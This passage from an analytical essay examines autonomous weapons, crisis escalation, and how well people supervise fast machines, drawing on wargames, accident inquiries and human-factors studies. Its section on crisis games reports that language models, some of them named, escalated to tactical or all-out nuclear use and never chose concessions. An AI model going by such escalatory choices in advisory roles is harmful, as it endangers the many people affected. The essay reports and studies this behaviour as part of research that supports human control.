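Autonomous weapons may also fail to recognise restraint. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by the researcher Burgess Laird, warns that an adversary may slow its operations to signal willingness to talk, but weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity could attack during the lull. It adds that leaders who fear a sudden attack at machine speed may strike first. Attacks on air defences could be especially dangerous, since Russia uses some of the same radars and command networks for its nuclear forces. The Center for a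 New American Security (CNAS, 2021) also warns that people could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war.

Writers often call this a "flash war", and Small Wars Journal calls it a flash crash on the battlefield. The comparison is with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when a large automated sell order hit a volatile American stock market. High-speed trading programs bought and resold to one another within seconds as prices fell. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

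The resemblance is that fast programs interacted in a way nobody had tested. But an exchange can halt all its traders at once, and no one has that authority over two armies. Exchanges also reversed some of the damage by cancelling thousands of trades, which is impossible after a ship has been sunk. Falling prices eventually attract buyers, which helps a market recover, but weakening an enemy may encourage another attack on it.

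A flash war would probably also spread more slowly than a stock market crash, because missiles need time to fly, launchers run out of ammunition, and most weapons that could widen a war still need an order. For the same reasons, it would probably begin among machines already within range of each other. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear of flash wars but objects that researchers have barely tested it. Most of the evidence so far comes from games.

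### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports a wargame about machine decisions and escalation. In the scenario, which Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

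The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, has described the moves in a wargame. The United States and Japan held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. Chinese AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

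The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". China launched a large missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets. They withdrew beyond missile range, and China declared victory. If play had continued, the American side would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

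RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but in the move-by-move account, confusion seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade was for. Replacing crews with machines can also make it easier to decide to fire first, even if the losses are easier to bear. China may have regarded uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk targets, but attacking them provoked a response that killed people.

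Waiting for a person also had a disadvantage in the game. The American and Japanese side relied mainly on human decisions and uncrewed equipment, which RAND considered the combination less likely to cause escalation. China relied more on machine decisions and crewed equipment. The American and Japanese side escalated less but lost the initiative.

This was one exploratory game set in an imagined future, and different players might have acted differently. It showed plausible ways for a crisis to go wrong, but not how often they would occur. It also predates the language models that researchers now use to play such games hundreds of times.

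### Language models in crisis games

Rivera, Schneider and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), and all five showed some form of escalation. Results from more recent experiments with newer models vary widely.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

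| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen very high levels of escalation. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

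Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Across 320 games with four models, 65% of the basic games ended in war, compared with 100% of those in which the players knew exactly when the game would end and 42.5% of those in which they could communicate.

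League and Dawson (2026) obtained a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their models, which set their own aims and described their moves freely, found ways out of a nuclear crisis in two versions of a border dispute. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and say they do not know which part of the design mattered. Still, their result suggests that some of the escalation in other games comes from the models' instructions.

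*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the set-up can affect launch rates. Nine models advised a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching always guaranteed victory. Each model faced each condition 30 times. When the nuclear power was already winning and the prompt was in English, launch rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for several others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese.

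The largest test used separate questions instead of continuous games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, with every question asked five times. On the escalation questions, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and chose actual use in under 2%. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of these questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others, so an adviser who asked again could get a different recommendation.

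Few of these experiments include people, so it is hard to tell whether the models are unusually aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared earlier models with 107 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models made similar choices to people in the first rounds and then diverged. They explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation.

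These games are weak evidence about robots in the field. The software that aims a ship's gun or steers a drone uses sensor readings to choose from a short list of permitted actions, and doesn't make strategic decisions such as whether to impose a blockade or threaten a nuclear strike. The results are more relevant to language models that advise commanders and planners. Even for these models, Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that the games should serve as stress tests, and that their results should not guide policy without an auditable safety case.

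### One false alarm in 1983

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) begins with the standard example in favour of human control. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov judged that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He reported the alarm as false. The most likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

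Petrov's case met every condition that favours waiting for a person. The satellite data were ambiguous without knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, a mistake could have started one, and he had a few minutes to think. A machine that passed on each detection as fact would have missed what he noticed.

But one correct decision is very little evidence of reliability. If officers in Petrov's position were right only 5% of the time, one of them could still be right on a single occasion, so even that rate is hard to rule out from his case alone. The case is also famous because it ended well, since a failure might have left few people to discuss it. And Petrov's job was to report, not to launch, so if he had reported an attack, his superiors might have doubted it.

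But human judgement failed in the same month. On 1 September, as Scharre recounts, the Soviet military shot down an airliner that had strayed into its airspace on the way from Alaska to Seoul, killing 269 people. In both cases, Soviet officers had to interpret an ambiguous object at a time of high tension, and only one group did so correctly.

### What delay can lose, and how to gain time

Waiting can also be disastrous when the warning is real. An air force that waits may lose its aircraft on the runway, and an enemy who expects it to wait has more reason to strike first. The Maritime Executive's *Fear, Pride or Miscalculation Could Start a War in the Pacific* describes a US-China simulation in which both sides feared that restraint would invite aggression and escalated quickly.

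This objection is strongest when the forces at risk are concentrated and easy to destroy. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate even after a first strike, so its leaders risk less by taking time to check a warning. Dispersing aircraft across many airfields has a similar effect. These preparations are expensive, but they make waiting less dangerous and give an enemy less reason to attack.

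Keeping rival drones and ships further apart also gains time, which could let a commander make a decision that would otherwise be left to an automatic gun. But both sides would have to accept limits on where they patrol, which is hard in waters that both claim.

Existing agreements fit uncrewed vessels poorly. According to Breaking Defense, some require precautions that these vessels cannot take, such as posting lookouts around the clock, while others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine commander, convened a wargame to test possible remedies, which ranged from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China.

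Hotlines let leaders explain an accident before the other side retaliates. The drop in wars when language models could communicate is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove that presidents would behave the same way. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI will affect such communication in both directions, since disinformation could undermine it while better early-warning tools could help. But a call takes minutes to arrange and understand, so in a 20-second exchange between machines, something else would have to stop the machines before leaders could talk.

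An automatic pause could do that. For example, a force's weapons could require human approval for any further attack after a set number of shots, or after the first shot at a crewed vessel. The exchange in Chicago stopped every trader at once, but a force that pauses alone may let its enemy keep firing. It could leave missile defence running and pause only attacks on ships, aircraft and launch sites. The crew's defences would still shoot down the incoming missile automatically, and a person would decide whether to sink the ship that launched it. Even this could be dangerous if the ship was about to launch again, because a force with few interceptors may have to destroy the launcher to survive.

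## How well do people supervise fast machines?

A person who takes over after an automatic pause must quickly work out what is happening and whether the machine has interpreted it correctly. Official investigations of three accidents show how hard this is. In each case a person could have held fire, and there was information nearby that gave a reason to do so.

### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

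On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and fighters. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what followed. The radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. A sailor queried its transponder, a device that answers a radio signal with an identifying code, and received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. But the query equipment could receive replies from only one area at a time, and the sailor had left it pointing near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

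The Vincennes radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. The captain had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although it was climbing. The captain decided to fire when it was about ten miles away, and two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet with about 290 people on board.

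The crew detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before the decision to fire. The captain knew about it for roughly four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final choice.

The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft's climb and its civilian transponder code. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people, so Montgomery's statement that the computer had classified the airliner correctly goes too far. The equipment also made it easier for the crew to make mistakes. The query device did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, and the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude.

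The petty officer's own screen showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The captain's adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but trusted the crew and passed the report on as fact. Meanwhile the captain was watching the gunboats, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply.

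The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. The ship had labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile" from the start, and Crowe thought the crew would have treated it much the same way without the F-14 error. If he was right, correct altitude reports might not have saved the airliner, because the crew needed proof that it was harmless and had little time to find any.

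The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, query equipment that follows the selected aircraft, and missile exercises in which some drones fly like airliners. They also wanted a stronger air-warfare coordinator, a post held that day by an inexperienced officer. They opposed disciplinary action. The military was judging its own officers and had reasons to be lenient, but the central finding about altitude is based on recorded data.

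### Two allied aircraft in Iraq

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder did not respond, most likely because its power supply had failed without warning the crew.

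According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the system's designers treated its operators, gives a figure of less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better, since its members had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements. They concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew also lacked a good view of the surrounding airspace, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States.

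Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation tiny. Both figures can be right because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, just as a fairly accurate machine would flag mostly civilians in a town with few fighters.

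US Central Command found no negligence, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This suggests that the procedures were at fault. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system. The British recommended a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

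### A cruiser in the Red Sea

On the night of 21 December 2024, aircraft from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, later fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile, fired about a minute later, passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

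Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, traces the error back several hours. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Observers on the Gettysburg later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone or something tagged the two jets "unknown". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and that the sailors on watch did not know their identification system was not working. The crew then mistook a jet for an incoming anti-ship missile.

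Neither account reports how long the captain had before the first shot. But after the first sign of a mistake, almost five minutes passed without an order from the strike group's battle watch captain to hold or cease fire.

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Investigators found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged the decision to fire wrong, given all the information available to him. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the error to too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", as subordinates did not challenge the error firmly enough. The summary omits the equipment faults, although a Navy officer told The War Zone that the identification problem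 affected other ships too.

The Navy relieved the captain, spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and started 15 training initiatives. Those numbers measure effort, but a better measure would be how often crews in exercises notice that their identification system has failed.

### Bias, awareness and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The Gettysburg's crew made something like the second mistake when they assumed their identification system was working.

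The Vincennes doesn't fit the pattern as well. The ship's system showed the right altitude, but the crew believed one another instead. A general instruction to distrust machines would have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who trusted their screens too much, but it might have made things worse in the Strait of Hormuz. Operators need to know when a particular machine is likely to be wrong.

Operators can find it hard to learn when to check a machine that rarely makes errors. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 1,000 alerts and each check takes 20 seconds. An operator who checks every alert spends about five and a half hours on checks for each error found. Skipping checks soon starts to seem sensible, especially when other work is waiting, and almost every skipped check turns out to have been unnecessary.

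Situation awareness means noticing what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. The Gettysburg's sailors noticed the jets but misidentified them. Automation can weaken this understanding because someone who plots each aircraft by hand has to think about all of them, while a supervisor may see only the computer's conclusion. When that conclusion is wrong, the supervisor has to work out the whole situation in the little time left.

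Supervisors can also lose the skills they would need to take over. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and an Army briefing said that some of their skills for keeping track of other aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley found that Patriot's designers had left operators to handle whatever the computer could not, without establishing whether people could do so. The Army then trained crews through rote drills. Because the computer handled the easy cases, crews got little practice in judgement before they met a hard one.

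### What experiments have measured

Accident reports cannot show how common automation bias is, because errors that supervisors catch do not lead to inquiries. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their first answer after seeing a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and compared participants with different levels of knowledge and experience of AI.

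People with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make people more confident in it before they know enough to recognise its mistakes. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected whether people switched their answers.

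This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about trained crews. The participants had no professional responsibility for the result, worked without a team and faced no incoming missile. The experiment also measured what they already knew about AI instead of teaching some of them about it, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. An officer may know a great deal about one weapon and little about AI in general, and the experiment cannot show which kind of knowledge matters more.

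*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to useless advice from a robot. Participants briefly saw images of people and decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and then the robot agreed or disagreed at random. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% after they heard the robot. The participants were not military personnel, and the images were hard to remember, which made outside advice more tempting. Still, the result shows that adding a person does little to correct a bad machine if the person defers to it.

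Experiments with serving personnel are less common, and some of the most useful ones measure overload instead of bias. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Participants had to redirect missiles to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and on situation awareness. The researchers suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

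### A person who can stop the machine

To stop a wrong shot, a supervisor needs information the machine has not already used, enough time, a control that reaches the weapon, and the authority to use it. A person who lacks any of these may formally be in the loop but cannot stop the shot.

On the night the Gettysburg fired, the knowledge and authority needed to stop it were split between different people. The jets' crews knew they were friendly but had no way to stop the missiles. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain could have ordered a cease-fire but did not yet understand what was happening.

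Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives two more examples in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He writes that someone on the Truman announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough. He also writes that an operator on the Gettysburg identified the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its investigation and relied on unnamed people, so these details are less certain than the official findings. They fit the finding that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

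In the Tornado case, as with the three reports in Khowst, the evidence was not independent. The Patriot battery queried the aircraft's transponder before firing and got no reply. But the computer had already classified the aircraft as a missile partly because there was no reply, so the query gave the crew almost no new evidence.

A supervisor who needs 5 seconds to notice a problem, 15 to check it and 5 to give an order is too slow to veto a weapon that will fire in 20 seconds. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air-defence systems, concludes that human control has in some situations become "effectively meaningless". That seems right for a Phalanx gun whose target is seconds away, but too strong for air defence in general, since a Patriot crew with a minute and a working data link might well recognise a friendly aircraft.

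Commanders could test whether supervisors catch a machine's mistakes by planting errors in exercises. Suppose a machine recommends 100 shots, five of them wrong. A supervisor who approves all 100 has only added delay. A supervisor who rejects four of the five wrong shots and two of the 95 right ones has prevented most of the mistakes while losing few correct shots. Commanders could not tell these two supervisors apart if the exercise recorded only whether someone pressed the approval button.

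### How many robots can one person direct?

A supervisor who could stop one machine may be unable to watch ten. Robot researchers estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich helped to develop in the early 2000s. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working well again. A common version of the formula is

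fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The operator can attend to four other robots during that minute before returning to the first.

This is the best case, because it assumes that robots need help one after another at perfectly regular intervals. In practice two often need it at once, and one has to wait. The table keeps the same average times but lets both vary at random, using a standard queueing model. (If r = IT/NT and there are N robots, the chance that n of them need attention is proportional to rⁿ × N!/(N − n)!.)

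| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 s |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s |

Five robots would keep the operator busy more than 70% of the time, the limit Cummings and Guerlain suggested, so four would be more sensible. Even with four, some waits would be much longer than the average.

Combat makes this worse because many requests arrive at once. If five drones reach a defended village together and each finds a possible target, the operator gets to the last one only after 60 seconds. If every drone needs an answer within 30 seconds, the operator can answer only two in time. The operator's average workload over an hour might look manageable even if the operator could not cope during that one minute.

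The operator also has to remember what each robot was doing. If that adds 15 seconds to every interaction, the formula gives 60/30 + 1 = 3 robots. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included such delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Estimates fell by 36% even for a highly automated system in which the person stepped in only for exceptions.

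### One commander and a hundred vehicles

A person can direct far more machines by giving orders to groups. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this in a programme called OFFSET, which sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at military training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one team's final exercise in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

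The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town and the vehicles. The commander picked a tactic, such as surveying a building, and said where to carry it out, rather than steering each vehicle. Software assigned vehicles to the task and planned their routes. The commander could then adjust the plan or start another. In fan-out terms, one interaction served a whole group, and the group could work for a long time before needing another.

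The researchers measured workload with sensors worn on the body and with the commander's own ratings. An algorithm used the sensor data to estimate five kinds of workload, including mental and visual effort, and to calculate an overall score. The score often crossed the threshold for overload, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions.

That is strong evidence that one trained person can direct about a hundred vehicles in a realistic setting. But there were very few commanders, and they used a system that their own team had built. Other staff looked after the vehicles in the field. The exercise used no live weapons, so the commander decided where groups should go and what they should do there, but did not have to decide whether to kill a particular person.

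If the commander also had to approve each attack, and each of 100 vehicles found one possible target, checking them all would take 25 minutes, assuming a proper check took 15 seconds. A person said to "control" a hundred armed drones might therefore control only their movements.

### Which remedies work?

Training is the most common recommendation after an accident, and how well it works depends heavily on what crews practise. After the Patriot losses, the Army changed the software and tested it with a newly trained unit. Hawley, who observed the preparations, reports that the soldiers completed the training events without reaching the required performance. Errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent in the test, and the unit had practised routines instead of the confusing situations it needed to prepare for.

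Letting people experience failures seems to work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with computer advice. Those who experienced rare computer failures during training later checked the advice more thoroughly, but some checking was still insufficient. The study was small and involved no combat, but it supports the proposal made after the Vincennes accident to mix imitation airliners into missile exercises, because crews would then experience a convincing false alarm in training before they faced one on duty.

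Displays that show uncertainty also have some experimental support. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a flight simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates on the aid's confidence were better at rejecting its wrong advice and stalled less often. But a machine can report high confidence and still be wrong, especially in situations its designers did not expect. Patriot's computer might have shown high confidence that the Tornado was a missile, because the aircraft met all its criteria for one. A display would have helped more if it had warned that those criteria were broad and that part of the evidence was a missing reply. More information also helps only if people look at it, and the adviser on the Vincennes did not check the altitude on his own console.

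A forced pause can make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such pauses in *To Trust or to Think*, including making people wait for the computer's suggestion or decide for themselves first. Across 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a crew might look for ways around them.

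The accidents suggest that a pause before firing should include a specific check, such as reading the altitude aloud from a second screen. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing path would have given the computer new evidence. But the captain of the Vincennes did wait, as the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about ten, and in that time he received a false report that made it look more dangerous. Even a useful check may take too long when a missile is 20 seconds from impact.

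When there are fewer alerts, people can give each one more attention. The clearest results come from hospitals, where nurses face constant alarms. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes how changing the settings on one ward's heart monitors cut audible alarms by 89%, with no reported harm to patients. A hospital can remove alarms that need no action, but removing alerts is riskier in air defence, because a contact that looks harmless may turn out to be an attack.

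Suppose 1,000 harmless aircraft and 20 attackers pass a radar in a month. A sensitive setting that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless aircraft produces 50 false alerts a month and misses about one attacker every five months. A stricter setting that catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% produces ten false alerts a month but misses one attacker every month. The stricter setting is better only if operators given the longer list would overlook more attackers than the stricter setting fails to flag. Engineers can measure this by testing both settings with the same crews before choosing one.

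## Do machines fight and plan better than people?

How closely a person should check a machine depends partly on which of them does the job better. Much of the public evidence comes from American tests in which software either flies a fighter aircraft, adjusting its controls many times a second, or drafts plans that would take a staff about a quarter of an hour. These jobs are so different that a program's success in a dogfight is almost no evidence that it could plan a raid.

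### Five wins in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight companies had spent less than a year teaching software to fly simulated F-16s in close-range gun fights. Software from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven entries and then won 5-0 against an experienced Air Force pilot, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot, call sign "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's highly selective course for weapons instructors.

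The scoring rewarded precise aim. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that a fighter did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. Between 500 and 3,000 feet, the damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, where d is the distance in feet, so a fighter did damage twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750. At 1,000 feet the cone is only about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. The software could adjust the controls 50 times a second, or ten times in the roughly fifth of a second a person needs to react to something they see.

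Pope and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's program, which came second and also beat a graduate of the instructors' course 5-0. One neural network chose among three others, each specialised in a different part of the fight, and the chosen network turned the current situation directly into stick and throttle movements. The program was reactive because it did not search through possible sequences of actions, though the network that made the choice worked somewhat like Gat's sequencer.

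The programs also received their opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor error. Commentators at the event said this never happens in real combat, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. Banger sat in a virtual-reality simulator with an imitation control stick. The simulator did not favour the software in every way, because it spared the pilot the intense acceleration of a real dogfight.

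Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, said Heron's program took shots pilots would never take in training. He also said it often made the basic mistake of turning towards where it expected the opponent to go rather than at the opponent, and that its better aim helped it recover. The 5-0 result is therefore good evidence that software can steer and aim better than a person when it knows exactly where everything is. It is much weaker evidence about tactics, since a program with ordinary aim might have lost after those mistakes.

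### From the simulator to the air

DARPA and the Air Force next put such software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 with two pilots aboard. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News (2024). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the mock fights against a piloted F-16 started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in a little over a second.

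The software flew the aircraft while the pilots monitored it and switched between programs. According to the U.S. Air Force, the pilots could disengage the software at any time and never had to. That is reassuring, but 21 flights are not many. Even if pilots needed to take over on one flight in ten on average, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing no takeovers in 21 flights.

Officials would not say how often the software won. DARPA's programme manager told Breaking Defense that the question "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing, because the aim was to test whether the software could fly safely. That is a fair aim, but it means the public cannot use these flights as evidence that software fights better than pilots. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that the secretary rode in an AI-controlled F-16 in May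 2024 while it chased a piloted jet. That flight showed official confidence in the software's safety but adds little evidence about how well it fights.

In a more realistic test in April 2026, the X-62's software used a real infrared sensor to find other aircraft and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). An intercept means reaching a position from which an attack would be possible. The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). An infrared sensor measures the direction of a heat source well but gives little direct information about its distance, so the software no longer had the perfect knowledge of 2020. To find out whether the software is better at this than people, the Air Force would have to give pilots the same sensor data and targets.

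The Air Force has since fitted standard F-16s with a kit that lets a pilot flip a switch to hand the flying to software or take it back. DARPA (2026) calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing, although here the pilot supervises the flying, not an attack. All these trials use mock fights, so nobody has had to authorise a live shot.

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that software now routinely flies mock dogfights and that the next step is combat beyond visual range. At that distance a missile may take a minute to arrive, and the pilot must choose between firing early, moving closer and turning away, often with only intermittent information about the enemy. This makes planning more important than in a dogfight, and fast, precise steering less so. DARPA's outgoing programme manager said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI would perform,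 and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

Four of the Air Force's first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to escort piloted fighters, are undergoing their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. Because these aircraft have no pilot aboard, a person would have to authorise a shot over a radio link or set rules for it before take-off. Tests of how well the aircraft fly can't show which method the Air Force should choose, or whether the link would survive jamming.

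### Ten options in eight seconds

The best-known tests of machine planning are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, which began in 2025. Companies and a team of military programmers get about two weeks to write software for one step of battle management, such as matching weapons to targets. Military crews in Las Vegas then work through a simulated fight. A later experiment, MASH, combined three of these steps.

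| Experiment | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025: what to do about a given target or unit | Baseline | Crews decided seven times faster | Software erred about as often as people |
| DASH 2, July 2025: which weapon to use | 3 options in 16 minutes | Software alone: 10 options in 8 seconds | Official accounts differ |
| DASH 3, September 2025: full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Software alone: under a minute | 48% of people's options viable, 97% of the best tool's |
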